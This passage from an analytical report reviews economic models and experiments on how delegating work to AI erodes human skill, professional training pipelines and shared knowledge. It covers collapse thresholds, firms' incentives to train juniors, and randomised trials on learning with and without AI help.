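Skill rises smoothly with practice, and no critical amount of practice appears in this range. As the abstract states, 20 per cent practice preserves 92 per cent more capability than the baseline, but skill is still less than a third of its full level. The smoothness also follows from the first equation. If a rule fixes delegation at D and we ignore the small constant, skill settles at 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D). With equal rates of learning and forgetting, skill falls gradually from two thirds when people delegate a quarter of the work to one third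 when they delegate 40 per cent and zero when they delegate half.

In these runs everyone practises part of the time. A profession in which a fifth of the hospitals never delegate differs, because their doctors keep full skill and can teach. The simulation includes a rough form of teaching. At each step 2 per cent of people leave and newcomers arrive with the population's average skill, so when skill declines, the next generation starts lower. When Park and colleagues instead gave newcomers a fixed skill of 0.5, the population still became dependent, but more slowly.

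### Shared knowledge as a by-product of private effort

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a community's shared general knowledge can collapse. Each person has to get two things right, a general one (how a disease works, say) and a particular one (what is wrong with this patient). Knowing the particular case is useless to someone who has the general part wrong. A person who works hard on a case learns about that case and also adds a little to the community's general knowledge, but gets no reward for adding to it. The AI advises only on the particular case, so better advice makes people work less, and they add less to general knowledge.

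The stock of general knowledge, X, measures how precisely the community knows the general state of the world. It is one divided by the variance of the community's estimate, and the updating rule is

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λE) + Σ².

E is the community's total effort, λ is the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is the amount by which the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less exact. For example, suppose the stock X is 4, effort adds 1, and Σ² is 0.05. The new work raises the stock to 5, which is a variance of 1/5, or 0.2. Change in the world then raises the variance to 0.25, which returns the stock to 4, so this is a steady state.

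If AI advice halves the effort and nothing else changes, the stock settles at 2.9. But the smaller stock reduces effort further, because work on particular cases is less rewarding when people have the general part wrong. The lower effort then shrinks the stock again. Whether this feedback dies out depends on the effort elasticity, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the critical value is 4. At that value, a 10 per cent cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

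The threshold elasticity of 4 comes from comparing people's effort with the effort needed to maintain general knowledge when that knowledge is nearly gone. Suppose the stock of general knowledge falls by a factor of 100. Change in the world degrades vague knowledge less than exact knowledge, so the effort needed to keep the stock level falls by a factor of 10,000. The chance of getting the general part right falls by a factor of 10, and so does the reward for effort. With an elasticity of 3, people cut their effort by a factor of 1,000, which leaves more than enough to maintain the stock, so it grows back. With an elasticity of 5, they cut it by a factor of 100,000 and the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 4, they cut it by a factor of 10,000, which is just enough to keep the stock level.

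With an elasticity below 4, the community has one positive steady state and reaches it from any positive starting point, so there is no trap. More accurate AI lowers that steady state without a jump. But as the accuracy of AI advice grows without limit, people's effort and the community's welfare both approach zero.

If the elasticity of effort with respect to incentives is above 4, the stock of knowledge has three steady states, at zero, at a high level, and at an unstable level in between. A stock that starts above the middle state moves to the high one, and a stock that starts below it falls to zero. More accurate AI raises the middle state and lowers the high one until they meet, at an accuracy that Acemoglu and colleagues call the complete-collapse threshold. Beyond it only the zero state is left, so the long-run stock drops suddenly to zero. At any accuracy below it, the middle state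 is a second threshold, below which the stock of knowledge collapses. Both thresholds require effort to respond very strongly to incentives.

They also need the assumption that particular knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. Otherwise, people would still put in some effort when general knowledge is zero, and that effort would produce general knowledge, so zero would not be a steady state.

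An outside source of general knowledge has the same effect. Acemoglu and colleagues add one in the form of synthetic data, which AI systems generate and check without human effort, as in formal proofs or games. The steady state at zero then becomes a low positive one. In the numerical example, if people stopped learning altogether, a source one hundredth as strong as the original human contribution would hold the stock of general knowledge at 11 per cent of its old level, and a source one tenth as strong would hold it at 34 per cent. The proof covers only the lowest and highest steady states, so a sudden drop from a high level to a low one remains possible.

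### Objections to the knowledge-collapse model

Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, accepts the basic mechanism, in which people have less reason to retrace the steps that produced knowledge when AI passes it on without friction. Most critics question whether this mechanism is strong enough to cause a collapse.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons: collective intelligence beyond AI-induced knowledge collapse* (not Lovett's paper, which has the same main title), object that the prediction of collapse depends entirely on an elasticity that nobody has measured. They expect it to vary between fields. Liability, licences and reputation keep doctors, lawyers and engineers working at their skills even when AI gives good answers, while effort may be much more elastic where people learn only to finish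 a task. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly note that compulsory years of training set a minimum level of effort in medicine. If they are right, radiology is more likely to face a gradual decline than a collapse of this type. The critical value of the elasticity is also uncertain. If general knowledge grew only with the square root of effort, the elasticity would have to exceed 8 for a collapse to occur.

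Kallel and El Louadi propose to measure the elasticity of effort by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times. Their elasticity measures how effort responds to the accuracy of AI, whereas the critical value of 4 applies to how effort responds to the reward for effort. They acknowledge that such a study would not recover the model's own parameter, so even a good estimate would need a further step before comparison with 4.

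Their second objection is that AI may produce general knowledge itself. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has added to biologists' shared knowledge. AI could also help people write up and share what they learn, so that each hour of effort contributes more. The synthetic-data extension partly addresses this objection, and another extension lets better AI improve the pooling of human knowledge. The stock of general knowledge still falls toward zero as advice becomes more accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough. But the synthetic-data extension keeps the strength of the synthetic source constant. Kallel and El Louadi argue that it should grow with the capability of AI, which could reverse the decline.

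This reversal would help oversight less than it seems to. If people learn general facts from an AI system and can't check them, the community may make better decisions without getting better at finding that system's errors.

The two papers also differ on whether the AI's advice gets worse. For Kallel and El Louadi, the theory's most distinctive prediction is that the advice later deteriorates as the human knowledge behind it declines. In the original model, the advice stays good, with constant accuracy, while knowledge collapses. A study that found no deterioration would therefore count against Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version, which they admit may misstate the original, but not against the original model.

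They cite suggestive evidence for the mechanism itself. The number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats, where it still happens but no longer helps others.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticizes the model's assumption that everyone is alike and lives for a single period. Real communities have older experts who no longer learn for private gain and spend their time passing knowledge on. She compares them to grandmothers past childbearing age, whom research on human evolution credits with keeping dependent children alive. In the model, such experts would add a flow of general knowledge that doesn't shrink when the young stop learning, so zero general knowledge would no longer be a steady state. Robbins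 rightly compares this to the synthetic-data result.

Today's senior experts were once learners, so they can supply a constant flow only if something keeps producing new ones. They therefore mainly provide a delay of about one working generation, which a society could use to rebuild training. Robbins proposes paid posts in which senior practitioners audit and correct AI output, as an alternative to making AI less accurate.

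### How many people would have to abstain

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, everyone receives the same AI advice. Under partial restraint, a fraction s of the community would go without that advice and share what it learns with everyone else. The following derivation for that case is this report's own.

Suppose a community has I members, a share s of whom don't have AI. Since nobody puts in less than zero effort, the community's total effort at any stock of knowledge is at least that of a separate community of s × I people without AI. By the updating rule, more effort means a larger stock in the next period, so if the two communities start with the same stock, the mixed community's stock never falls below the smaller community's. If the smaller community could sustain a positive stock, the mixed one can too, provided that it starts above the smaller community's tipping point.

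When the elasticity is below 4, any number of people who learn without AI (abstainers) can sustain some knowledge. Above 4, sustaining knowledge requires a minimum number of abstainers. If that minimum is 1,000, then 1,000 abstainers are enough whatever the size of the community, which is 10 per cent of 10,000 people and 1 per cent of 100,000.

The bound is exact when the advice is so good that its users learn nothing. The table shows this case for the earlier example, with the stock starting at its full level of 4. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that a person's effort adds only a little to what they already know about their own case.

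| Share who abstain from AI | Settled stock, elasticity 3 | Settled stock, elasticity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% | 61% |
| 30% | 47% | 30% |
| 20% | 34% | 0 |
| 10% | 17% | 0 |

With an elasticity of 5, the collapse threshold is an abstaining share of about 26 per cent. Below that share, even the abstainers give up learning, because too few people are adding to general knowledge to make it worthwhile. If AI users still made a tenth of an abstainer's effort, the threshold would fall to 18 per cent. Pooling knowledge with a second community of the same size would instead halve the threshold from 26 to 13 per cent. The percentages depend on the example, but in general the threshold falls as the community grows or AI users make more effort.

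The threshold also depends on the assumption that abstainers learn only as much as benefits them. If abstaining institutions instead require a fixed amount of unaided work, as teaching hospitals do, no share of abstainers leads to a collapse. With effort fixed at its original level, the stock settles at 73 per cent when half the institutions abstain, at 48 per cent when a fifth do, and at 34 per cent when a tenth do. A fixed rule had a similar effect in the other three models, where skill fell smoothly once the amount of delegation stopped responding to results. In these models, restraint that people can abandon when it stops benefiting them is therefore more fragile than restraint under a rule, even if the same number of people start out practising it.

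The derivation concerns a community's shared knowledge, which can outlast the people who know how to use it. Someone who relies on AI benefits from what the abstainers publish, but may still be unable to read a scan. The share of people who must abstain to preserve general knowledge could therefore be smaller than the share needed to supply enough overseers.

### A moratorium followed by a cap

For communities that could fall into the trap, Acemoglu and colleagues propose adding random noise to the AI's personal advice to carry out the moratorium and the cap. The noise would first make the advice useless, so that people had to learn for themselves again. It would then only limit accuracy to the level that gives the highest long-run welfare.

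The MIT Stone Center's summary calls the two-phase policy necessary, but in the paper the first phase is unnecessary if the stock of shared knowledge is already large enough. It works only if the stock is still above the tipping point that would exist without AI. Below that point, even a permanent ban would come too late. The paper also ranks policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so welfare lost during a moratorium of any finite length does not affect the ranking. A government that had to defend ten years without useful AI advice would count that loss.

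The cap would leave little room for error. In very large communities, the best accuracy approaches a fixed fraction of the accuracy at which collapse is complete. That fraction is the elasticity divided by one plus the elasticity, which is 83 per cent for an elasticity of 5 and never below 80 per cent where a trap exists. Acemoglu and colleagues emphasize that the best policy stays away from the tipping point, but a regulator who didn't know the elasticity and set the cap a quarter too high could cross it.

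The other models differ on whether a temporary moratorium would be enough. In the model of Frigerio and colleagues it could be, because skills recover quickly and the population would then stay in its high-skill state unless AI was very beneficial. In the simulations of Park and colleagues, with an AI at 0.9 of expert performance, a pause would probably only postpone the loss, because people would gradually become dependent again when the AI returned. Compulsory practice would therefore have to continue.

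Kallel and El Louadi consider a cap on accuracy politically infeasible. No developer has a reason to make its own product less accurate, and one that did so alone would lose customers to competitors. An international rule would have to define accuracy across many kinds of task and verify it in countries that benefit from ignoring the rule. Kallel and El Louadi think rules within single professions and warnings like those on medicines are more feasible.

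They put more hope in the paper's other remedy, pooling human knowledge more effectively. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare and makes a collapse less likely. It also lowers the share of people who must abstain from AI, because the outcome depends on how many people learn without AI and share the results. A hospital that keeps its doctors reading scans unaided would therefore do more for the profession if it also published its difficult cases and errors.

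## Models of why firms stop training newcomers

People who work without AI can preserve a profession's knowledge only if newcomers have somewhere to learn it, and in most professions they learn on the job. Employers therefore decide how many people get to practise. Most employers train newcomers only while it is profitable, and several economists have modelled how AI changes that.

### How juniors pay for their training

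The economist Gary Becker argued that firms have little reason to pay for general skills, meaning skills that other employers can also use. A law firm that spends years turning a graduate into a good lawyer may lose that lawyer to a rival that spent nothing on training and so can offer a higher salary. The graduate has more reason to pay, but usually has no savings, and banks can't repossess a skill, so they don't lend against it.

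Juniors therefore compensate the firm for their training through their work. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano, gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts, or $800,000 to $1.2 million for 2,000 hours a year. The associate accepts lower pay in return for learning the trade, and the firm recovers its training costs before a rival can hire the associate away.

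If AI reviews the contracts, juniors no longer do the work that compensated the firm for training them. Garicano calls this the "AI-Becker problem". Firms used to accept the risk that people would leave once trained, because those people had done useful work during their training. Without that work, a firm loses its investment whenever someone it has trained leaves.

### Why the critical ratio is Euler's number

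Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. The junior has no money and cannot make a binding promise to pay later, so the firm stretches out the training to get more work from the junior. A simplified calculation gives the same critical value as the paper and shows where that value comes from.

Let Y be what a fully trained lawyer produces in a year, T the length of training in years, and r the yearly rate at which people discount future income. Suppose that the firm keeps everything the junior produces during training and that teaching costs it nothing. The junior can leave at any time and earn whatever their current skills are worth.

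The firm can't teach everything at once, because the junior would then leave. With five years of training left and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the prospect of earning Y after graduation is worth as much as earning 61 per cent of Y from today, so a junior who already produces more than that will leave. The firm therefore teaches just enough each year to make staying worthwhile. If training lasts T years and the discount rate is r, the junior's output starts at Y × e^(−rT) and grows at the rate r until it reaches Y.

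Because output grows exactly as fast as discounting shrinks its value, every year of the junior's work is worth the same to the firm at the outset. Its total profit is

T × Y × e^(−rT).

A longer apprenticeship gives the firm more years of work, but the junior must start with less skill. Profit is highest when the apprenticeship lasts T = 1/r years, which is ten years at a discount rate r of 10 per cent. The junior then starts at Y/e (e ≈ 2.718), or about 37 per cent of a trained lawyer's output Y.

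Now suppose that nobody pays for work that AI can do alone. If AI alone produces less than Y/e, training stays the same because the firm's best plan already starts the junior above that level. If AI produces more than Y/e, the firm has to bring the junior up to AI's level before the junior earns it anything, and it has less knowledge left to sell. *Training in the Age of AI* separates these cases using what it calls the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

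The table applies the calculation to a lawyer who produced 100 a year before AI. In the last two columns, AI also makes trained lawyers more productive. The table gives profit as a percentage of profit before AI.

| AI alone produces | Training, trained lawyer produces 100 | Profit | Training, trained lawyer produces 160 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 years | 100% | 10 years | 160% |
| 50 | 6.9 years | 94% | 10 years | 160% |
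| 80 | 2.2 years | 49% | 6.9 years | 151% |
| 95 | 0.5 years | 13% | 5.2 years | 135% |

If AI alone produces 50 and a trained lawyer with AI produces 160, the ratio is 3.2, which is above e. Training still takes ten years and earns the firm more than before. If AI produces 80 and a trained lawyer still produces 100, the ratio is 1.25. The firm can then sell only about two years of training, and its profit halves.

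A ratio below e does not imply collapse, however. With AI at 80 and trained lawyers at 160, the ratio is 2, and training juniors is still 50% more profitable than it was before AI. Garicano and Rayo claim only that careers are "guaranteed viable" above e, meaning at least as profitable as before AI. Below e, that guarantee no longer holds, and further advances in AI threaten a collapse.

Training collapses when the profit no longer covers the cost of teaching, which the calculation leaves out. If teaching cost half of the old profit and trained lawyers still produced 100, a firm would stop training at a ratio of about 1.26. Very similar firms could stop almost all at once, while firms with different costs would stop one by one. Firms might get little warning from their profits, which fall by only 6 per cent as AI's output rises from 37 to 50 and then by 36 percentage points as it rises from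 80 to 95.

No particular level of AI capability triggers the collapse, because a more capable AI can raise or lower the ratio. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) quotes Rayo describing a race between a floor, the work AI does alone, and a ceiling, the work a trained person does with AI. An employer would have to measure both to find the ratio between them for a particular job, and I know of no profession in which anyone has done so.

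Rayo wants universities to teach students enough that they start work above AI's level. In the calculation, juniors who finish the shorter training are as skilled as their predecessors, so faster training need not weaken oversight. But someone still has to teach them the skills that AI has made worthless in the job market, because overseers need those skills to check AI's routine work.

### Ide's estimate of lost growth

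*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models a whole economy in which newcomers acquire tacit knowledge, the practical judgment that people can't fully write down, by doing routine tasks beside an expert. In investment banking, for example, a junior can follow the standard procedure for verifying documents but needs judgment to notice an anomaly that the procedure misses. If machines take over the routine tasks, fewer novices work with experts. Employers in the model automate more of this work than is best for society because today's experts collect the savings, while later generations lose the knowledge.

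Ide estimates the yearly loss of growth in output per person, in percentage points, as

100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)].

Here g is the growth rate before automation (2 per cent) and a is the share of entry-level tasks that firms automate. x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge (65 per cent), and θ measures how unequal experts' skills are (0.5). T is now the length of each career stage, 20 years as a novice and 20 as an expert. With a = 5 per cent the loss is 0.05 points a year, and with a = 30 per cent it is 0.35.

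In the 30 per cent case, Ide assumes that AI also gives a one-time productivity gain of 7 per cent. Slower growth cancels that gain within 20 years, and by 2100 output is 14 per cent below its path without AI. Ide says the exercise is neither a formal calibration nor a forecast. It treats all AI adoption as automation and ignores any help AI gives to innovation.

The formula describes a gradual loss, which at a = 50 per cent is 0.6 points, roughly in line with the smaller cases. But the model behind it also has a collapse threshold. Depending on the cost of machines and the initial stock of tacit knowledge, the economy settles into strong growth, weaker growth, or what Ide calls "Learning Breakdown", in which tacit knowledge erodes until growth stops. Two economies with the same machines can therefore end up in different states. The estimate of 0.05 to 0.35 points assumes that the economy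 avoids the breakdown, so it isn't evidence that a breakdown is impossible.

A later version of the model is simpler and gradual throughout. Each novice inherits the skill of one expert, and growth depends on how many novices each expert takes on. With θ = 0.5, output grows by 41 per cent per generation if each expert has two novices, by 22 per cent with one and a half, and not at all with one. In this version, the best experts, from whom novices would learn most, are also the first to prefer machines, because better routine work adds more to their output than to a mediocre expert's, while even free junior labour can save no more than the junior's wage.

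In Ide's calculation, if automation eliminates entry-level jobs for twenty years and the jobs then come back, growth returns to its old rate, but the stock of tacit knowledge is permanently smaller than it would have been. This differs from the hysteresis of a collapsed profession, because learning resumes as soon as the jobs do.

Ide also considers AI co-pilots, which give experts advice that once required long experience. Co-pilots make up part of the loss by helping people who learned too little as novices. But they also weaken novices' reasons to learn by doing, since the advice will be there later. Novices therefore want fewer apprenticeships, in addition to experts offering fewer because of automation. The help co-pilots give doesn't preserve human oversight, because a co-pilot can restore an expert's output without restoring the ability to check or replace an AI system.

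### Hiring freezes that end by themselves

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model firms that divide a fixed amount of work between juniors and seniors. In each period a working junior acquires senior skills with probability q. Juniors leave the labour market with probability dₗ and seniors with probability dₕ. For the number of seniors to stay constant, promotions must replace departures, so the number of juniors per senior settles at

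dₕ / [q × (1 − dₗ)].

This ratio does not depend on productivity. If AI makes workers more productive, firms eventually employ fewer juniors and seniors in the same proportion. If AI makes juniors learn faster, the ratio falls permanently, because firms need fewer juniors to replace each departing senior.

The effects are harsher in the short run. The table is based on one of the paper's simulations, in which AI raises a senior's output by 73 per cent and a junior's by 2 per cent. The head counts follow from the paper's equations.

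| Period | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 |
| 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 |

The existing seniors can suddenly do nearly all the work, so firms almost stop employing juniors. One period later, too few people have become seniors, so firms hire juniors again to fill the gap. Friebel and colleagues call the people who arrive during the freeze a "lost cohort".

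Faster learning can increase the stock of experts. In another of the paper's examples, when q rises from 0.1 to 0.95, the number of juniors per senior falls from 7.5 to 0.8 and the number of seniors grows from 11 to 39. The model does not address whether AI speeds up the learning of unaided skill.

The economy in this model always returns to the same steady state, whatever the initial number of seniors, so it has no collapse threshold. This is because the model assumes that juniors learn by doing tasks, without needing a senior to teach them, and that firms always need people to do the work. If every senior vanished, firms would give all the tasks to juniors, and in the simulation above about 40 per cent of those juniors would be seniors by the next period.

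A freeze like the one in the table, which removes about 40 per cent of the seniors in one period, could be more dangerous in a profession where experts must do the teaching. In the worked model of a self-training profession, such a sudden loss can push a weakened profession past its tipping point, after which reopening the posts may not help.

### The shared pool and the hardest work

Lovett extends Becker's problem from a single firm to the pool of experts a whole profession shares. He compares firms that cut junior posts and rely on experts trained elsewhere to herders who each gain by adding animals to a common pasture but share the damage from overgrazing.

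He limits the argument to occupations where AI takes over the tasks on which beginners learn, schools can't teach the same skills, and employers draw on a common pool of experts that shrinks when they stop training beginners. Nursing and the building trades are less exposed because beginners learn through physical work. The argument doesn't cover professions that AI makes unnecessary.

Lovett describes the depletion of the pool as a prediction, not an observed outcome. He also cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that sustained shared resources for long periods by deciding who could use them, monitoring use and penalizing abuse. Professions with licensing bodies already have some of the means to do this. His paper gives reasons to expect decline, but it has no equations, so it cannot show whether the decline would be gradual.

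*The Capability Transfer* models a single firm and predicts that AI will first reduce demand for juniors by doing their routine tasks. Later, as AI covers more of the seniors' work too, the firm gives that work to juniors who use AI, at about a third of the cost. In the main simulation, juniors rise from 58 to 66 per cent of staff by 2035. A firm could therefore employ many juniors and still produce few experts, so the number of young staff is an unreliable sign of training.

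In this model, juniors become seniors only by doing unaided work for which they are answerable. If a firm uses AI for every task AI can handle, juniors can learn only from the remaining tasks, which become fewer as AI improves. Juniors who once progressed from routine cases to hard ones must now start with the hard ones. In radiology, a trainee would have to start with unusual scans without first reading thousands of ordinary ones.

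This conclusion depends on the firm's rule for using AI. If a teaching hospital had trainees read ordinary scans unaided and answer for the results, even when software could read those scans, its supply of practice cases would not shrink as AI improved.

The simulated firm loses no output until 2032, when it has fewer seniors than the remaining work requires. The loss reaches 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 9 per cent by 2050. The firm's capacity to do the work that AI does not cover falls much earlier and further, by 41 to 79 per cent between 2035 and 2050. The number of seniors has been declining all along, although the start of the output loss could look like a collapse. The dates are uncertain because nobody has measured how fast AI absorbs the judgment of senior staff.

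### Where the cliffs are, and what restraint would change

| Model | Where a sudden change can occur | What a few restraining firms would change |
|---|---|---|
| Garicano and Rayo | The returns to training, when profit falls below the cost of teaching | They keep training at a loss or with a subsidy, and other firms face the same returns as before |
| Ide (2025 version) | The cost of machines and the initial stock of tacit knowledge | They reduce the share of entry-level work that machines do |
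| Friebel and colleagues | Hiring, in the short run only | They soften the shortage of seniors after a freeze |
| Lovett | Not specified | They refill the pool, and firms that don't train hire from it |
| *The Capability Transfer* | None, apart from the late start of the output loss | They produce their own seniors |

In Ide's formula, lowering the automated share of entry-level work from 30 to 25 per cent would reduce the loss of growth from 0.35 to 0.28 percentage points a year. Because the reduction is nearly proportionate, restraint by even a small group of firms would help. But if the most skilled experts have the strongest reason to automate, the firms that hold back may lack the best teachers.

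Becker's problem could create a threshold below which training collapses, although none of these models includes one. Suppose a firm gains 100, after paying the salary, from each expert it trains and keeps, and training each junior costs 30 after subtracting the value of the junior's work. If experts spread evenly across all firms, a training firm keeps a share of its graduates equal to the share of firms that train. Each training firm therefore expects to gain 100 per graduate when every firm trains and 50 when half do. Once fewer than 30 per cent train, the expected gain is less than the cost, and the remaining firms have a reason to stop too.

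If AI takes over the juniors' work and the net cost of training rises to 60, the threshold also rises to 60 per cent. AI could therefore cause a collapse in a profession where the share of firms that train had been stable until then. A rule obliging 40 per cent of firms to train would still produce experts, but it would not persuade other firms to train. A rule covering 65 per cent would make training worthwhile for the rest.

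The threshold in this example depends on how much a firm gains from each expert it keeps when experts are scarce. If halving the number of training firms doubled that gain, the two effects would cancel and the threshold would disappear. But scarce experts can also demand higher salaries, which would leave the firm with less of the gain. A subsidy avoids this uncertainty by lowering the cost of training directly. Silicon Continent cites Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide certified training that develops judgment. In the example, a subsidy of 30 per trainee would bring the threshold back down to 30 per cent.

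## Experiments on skill when AI help is given and then removed

Most of the models that produce a sudden collapse assume that people lose skill when they delegate and then delegate more as a result. Park and colleagues also assume that relearning slows as skill falls. Randomised trials can test such assumptions. Because researchers assign AI help at random, they can attribute later differences to the help and not to the kind of person who seeks it. In the usual design, one group practises with AI, and then everyone takes the same test without it.

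### Skill that fades and skill that never forms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest trials of this kind, held in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam on similar problems. During practice, some classes had only books and notes. Others also had either GPT Base, a chat program built on GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, a version that teachers had supplied with correct solutions and common mistakes and that was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

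Students with only books earned about 28 per cent of the practice marks, against 42 per cent with GPT Base and about 65 per cent with GPT Tutor. In the exam, which everyone took without help, the books-only and GPT Tutor groups both earned about 32 per cent. The GPT Base group earned 27 per cent, which is 17 per cent lower than the books-only group's score. The standard errors that Bastani and colleagues report are consistent with a loss of about 3 to 30 per cent with GPT Base and up to about 9 per cent with GPT Tutor.

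This result doesn't show forgetting, because the exam came at the end of the same session and the GPT Base students may have gained less from practice. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, makes the general point that scoring below people who practised is different from falling below one's own starting level. Park and colleagues treat the 17 per cent as a loss that built up over four sessions, but it is an average over four exams, each on that day's topic.

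In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. The assisted group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken without AI. This gap of 0.74 standard deviations puts the typical AI user below about three quarters of the control group.

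Shen and Tamkin also report a 17 per cent gap, but the match with the school trial is a coincidence. Out of 100 marks, the programmers scored about 15 fewer than their control group and the students about 5 fewer. The programmers also didn't lose any existing knowledge, since the library was new to all of them. Shen and Tamkin attribute the control group's higher scores to the errors its members met and fixed on their own.

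*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested skills people already had. The researchers recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Participants solved 11 or 12 fraction problems, or answered 5 reading questions from practice material for the SAT college entrance exam. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the correct solutions already loaded. The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone.

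| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this screen by copying the AI's answers. Exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, a pretest screened people before they could use the AI, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6.

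Adults who can subtract fractions don't forget how in ten minutes, so something other than decay must explain the gap. One possible cause is reduced effort. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and the AI group skipped more. If they could have solved all the extra problems they skipped, the skipping would explain about half the gap in each experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. This effect might disappear overnight or keep people from practising for years.

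These trials support the claim that people learn less from practicing with an AI that gives them answers than from practicing without it, but the models depend on a stronger claim. For the decay of existing skills, Frigerio and colleagues rely on older research, which implies that people lose half of an unused cognitive skill within weeks to months.

### How long losses last and how fast skill returns

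Few trials test people again later, and the results differ. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial in which Barcaui let some of 120 participants use a chatbot without restriction while studying. On a surprise test 45 days later, they scored 11 percentage points below those who studied in traditional ways. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an assistant instead raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who asked it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had access. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so stronger students may have preferred explanations.

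In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, which Trattner summarises, people judged claims more accurately while an AI helped them, but their accuracy before each session's help did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI fell from week to week. No group worked without AI over the same weeks, so other causes could explain the fall. In a decision-making task, Karny and colleagues found neither a later loss of skill nor a lasting gain.

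None of these studies measured how fast skill returns. A score after 45 days doesn't show how quickly people would improve if they started practising again. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, included an unaided phase after a phase with optional AI help. In the unaided phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. The researchers varied the cost of help at random, but participants chose whether to ask for it, so slower solvers may have asked more often. A single final phase also can't show recovery over time.

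To test for hysteresis, experiments still need to measure how fast people relearn lost skills. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, recovery is fastest for people with the least skill, while in the model by Park and colleagues it is fastest at about half of full skill. To test which is right, researchers could teach people an invented task, keep them from practising it for different lengths of time, and then test them repeatedly as they practise again. Some participants would have to lose more than half their skill, because above that level both models predict that people who have lost more will recover faster. The losses in the trials above are probably too small to tell the models apart. Park and colleagues cite the GPT Tutor students as people who "recovered fully", but those students were a separate group with no loss to recover from.

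A little indirect evidence supports the idea that learning requires some existing skill. Fan reviews a semester-long trial with 329 students in which Alsaiari and colleagues compared types of AI feedback. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high when they received specific directions as when they received only prompts to reflect. Novices often couldn't act on a reflective prompt. This suggests that someone with very little skill left would need a teacher as well as time to practise, so recovery would depend more on the supply of teachers. But revising coursework is very different from rebuilding a lost professional skill.

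### Whether reliance grows as skill falls

Huang and Vishnoi assume that people delegate more when the AI does better than they do. The students in Turkey behaved roughly as this assumption predicts. GPT Base answered correctly only 51 per cent of the time, but students working from books earned 28 per cent of the marks, and the message GPT Base users sent most often was "What is the answer?" A proper test, which none of these trials ran, would lower the skill of randomly chosen people and see whether they then delegate more.

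Liu and colleagues offer evidence that seems to count against the assumption. In the second fractions experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, 27 per cent said they asked for hints or clarifications, and 12 per cent said they didn't use the AI. These groups had similar pretest scores, so weaker people did not appear to delegate more. But the pretest had only three easy problems. The people who didn't use the AI solved 89 per cent of the final problems, against 77 per cent in the control group. Random assignment had made the AI and control groups alike overall, so the non-users were probably more able or more motivated from the start in ways the pretest missed.

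Reliance can grow within a single session. Four of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial began by asking the assistant a question or two and ended by having it write all their code. They averaged 35 per cent on the quiz, while those who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent. However, the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have pushed people to delegate regardless of the effect on their skill.

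Students in the GPT Base group did not think they had learned less than others. If people don't notice they are losing skill, they can't respond by delegating more, and the feedback in the models weakens. They also have no reason to practise more, so a slow loss could continue without any feedback.

Rules that limit delegation remove the low-skill trap in several models, but Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies suggest that people may not follow them. In the first pilot, 35 per cent of the no-AI group used AI anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent did so despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to confirm that people were complying. These were online workers on a short task, and doctors, who could lose their licences, may comply more often. A hospital that requires trainees to read some scans unaided would still have to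 check that they do.

### Catching errors in work that one has not done

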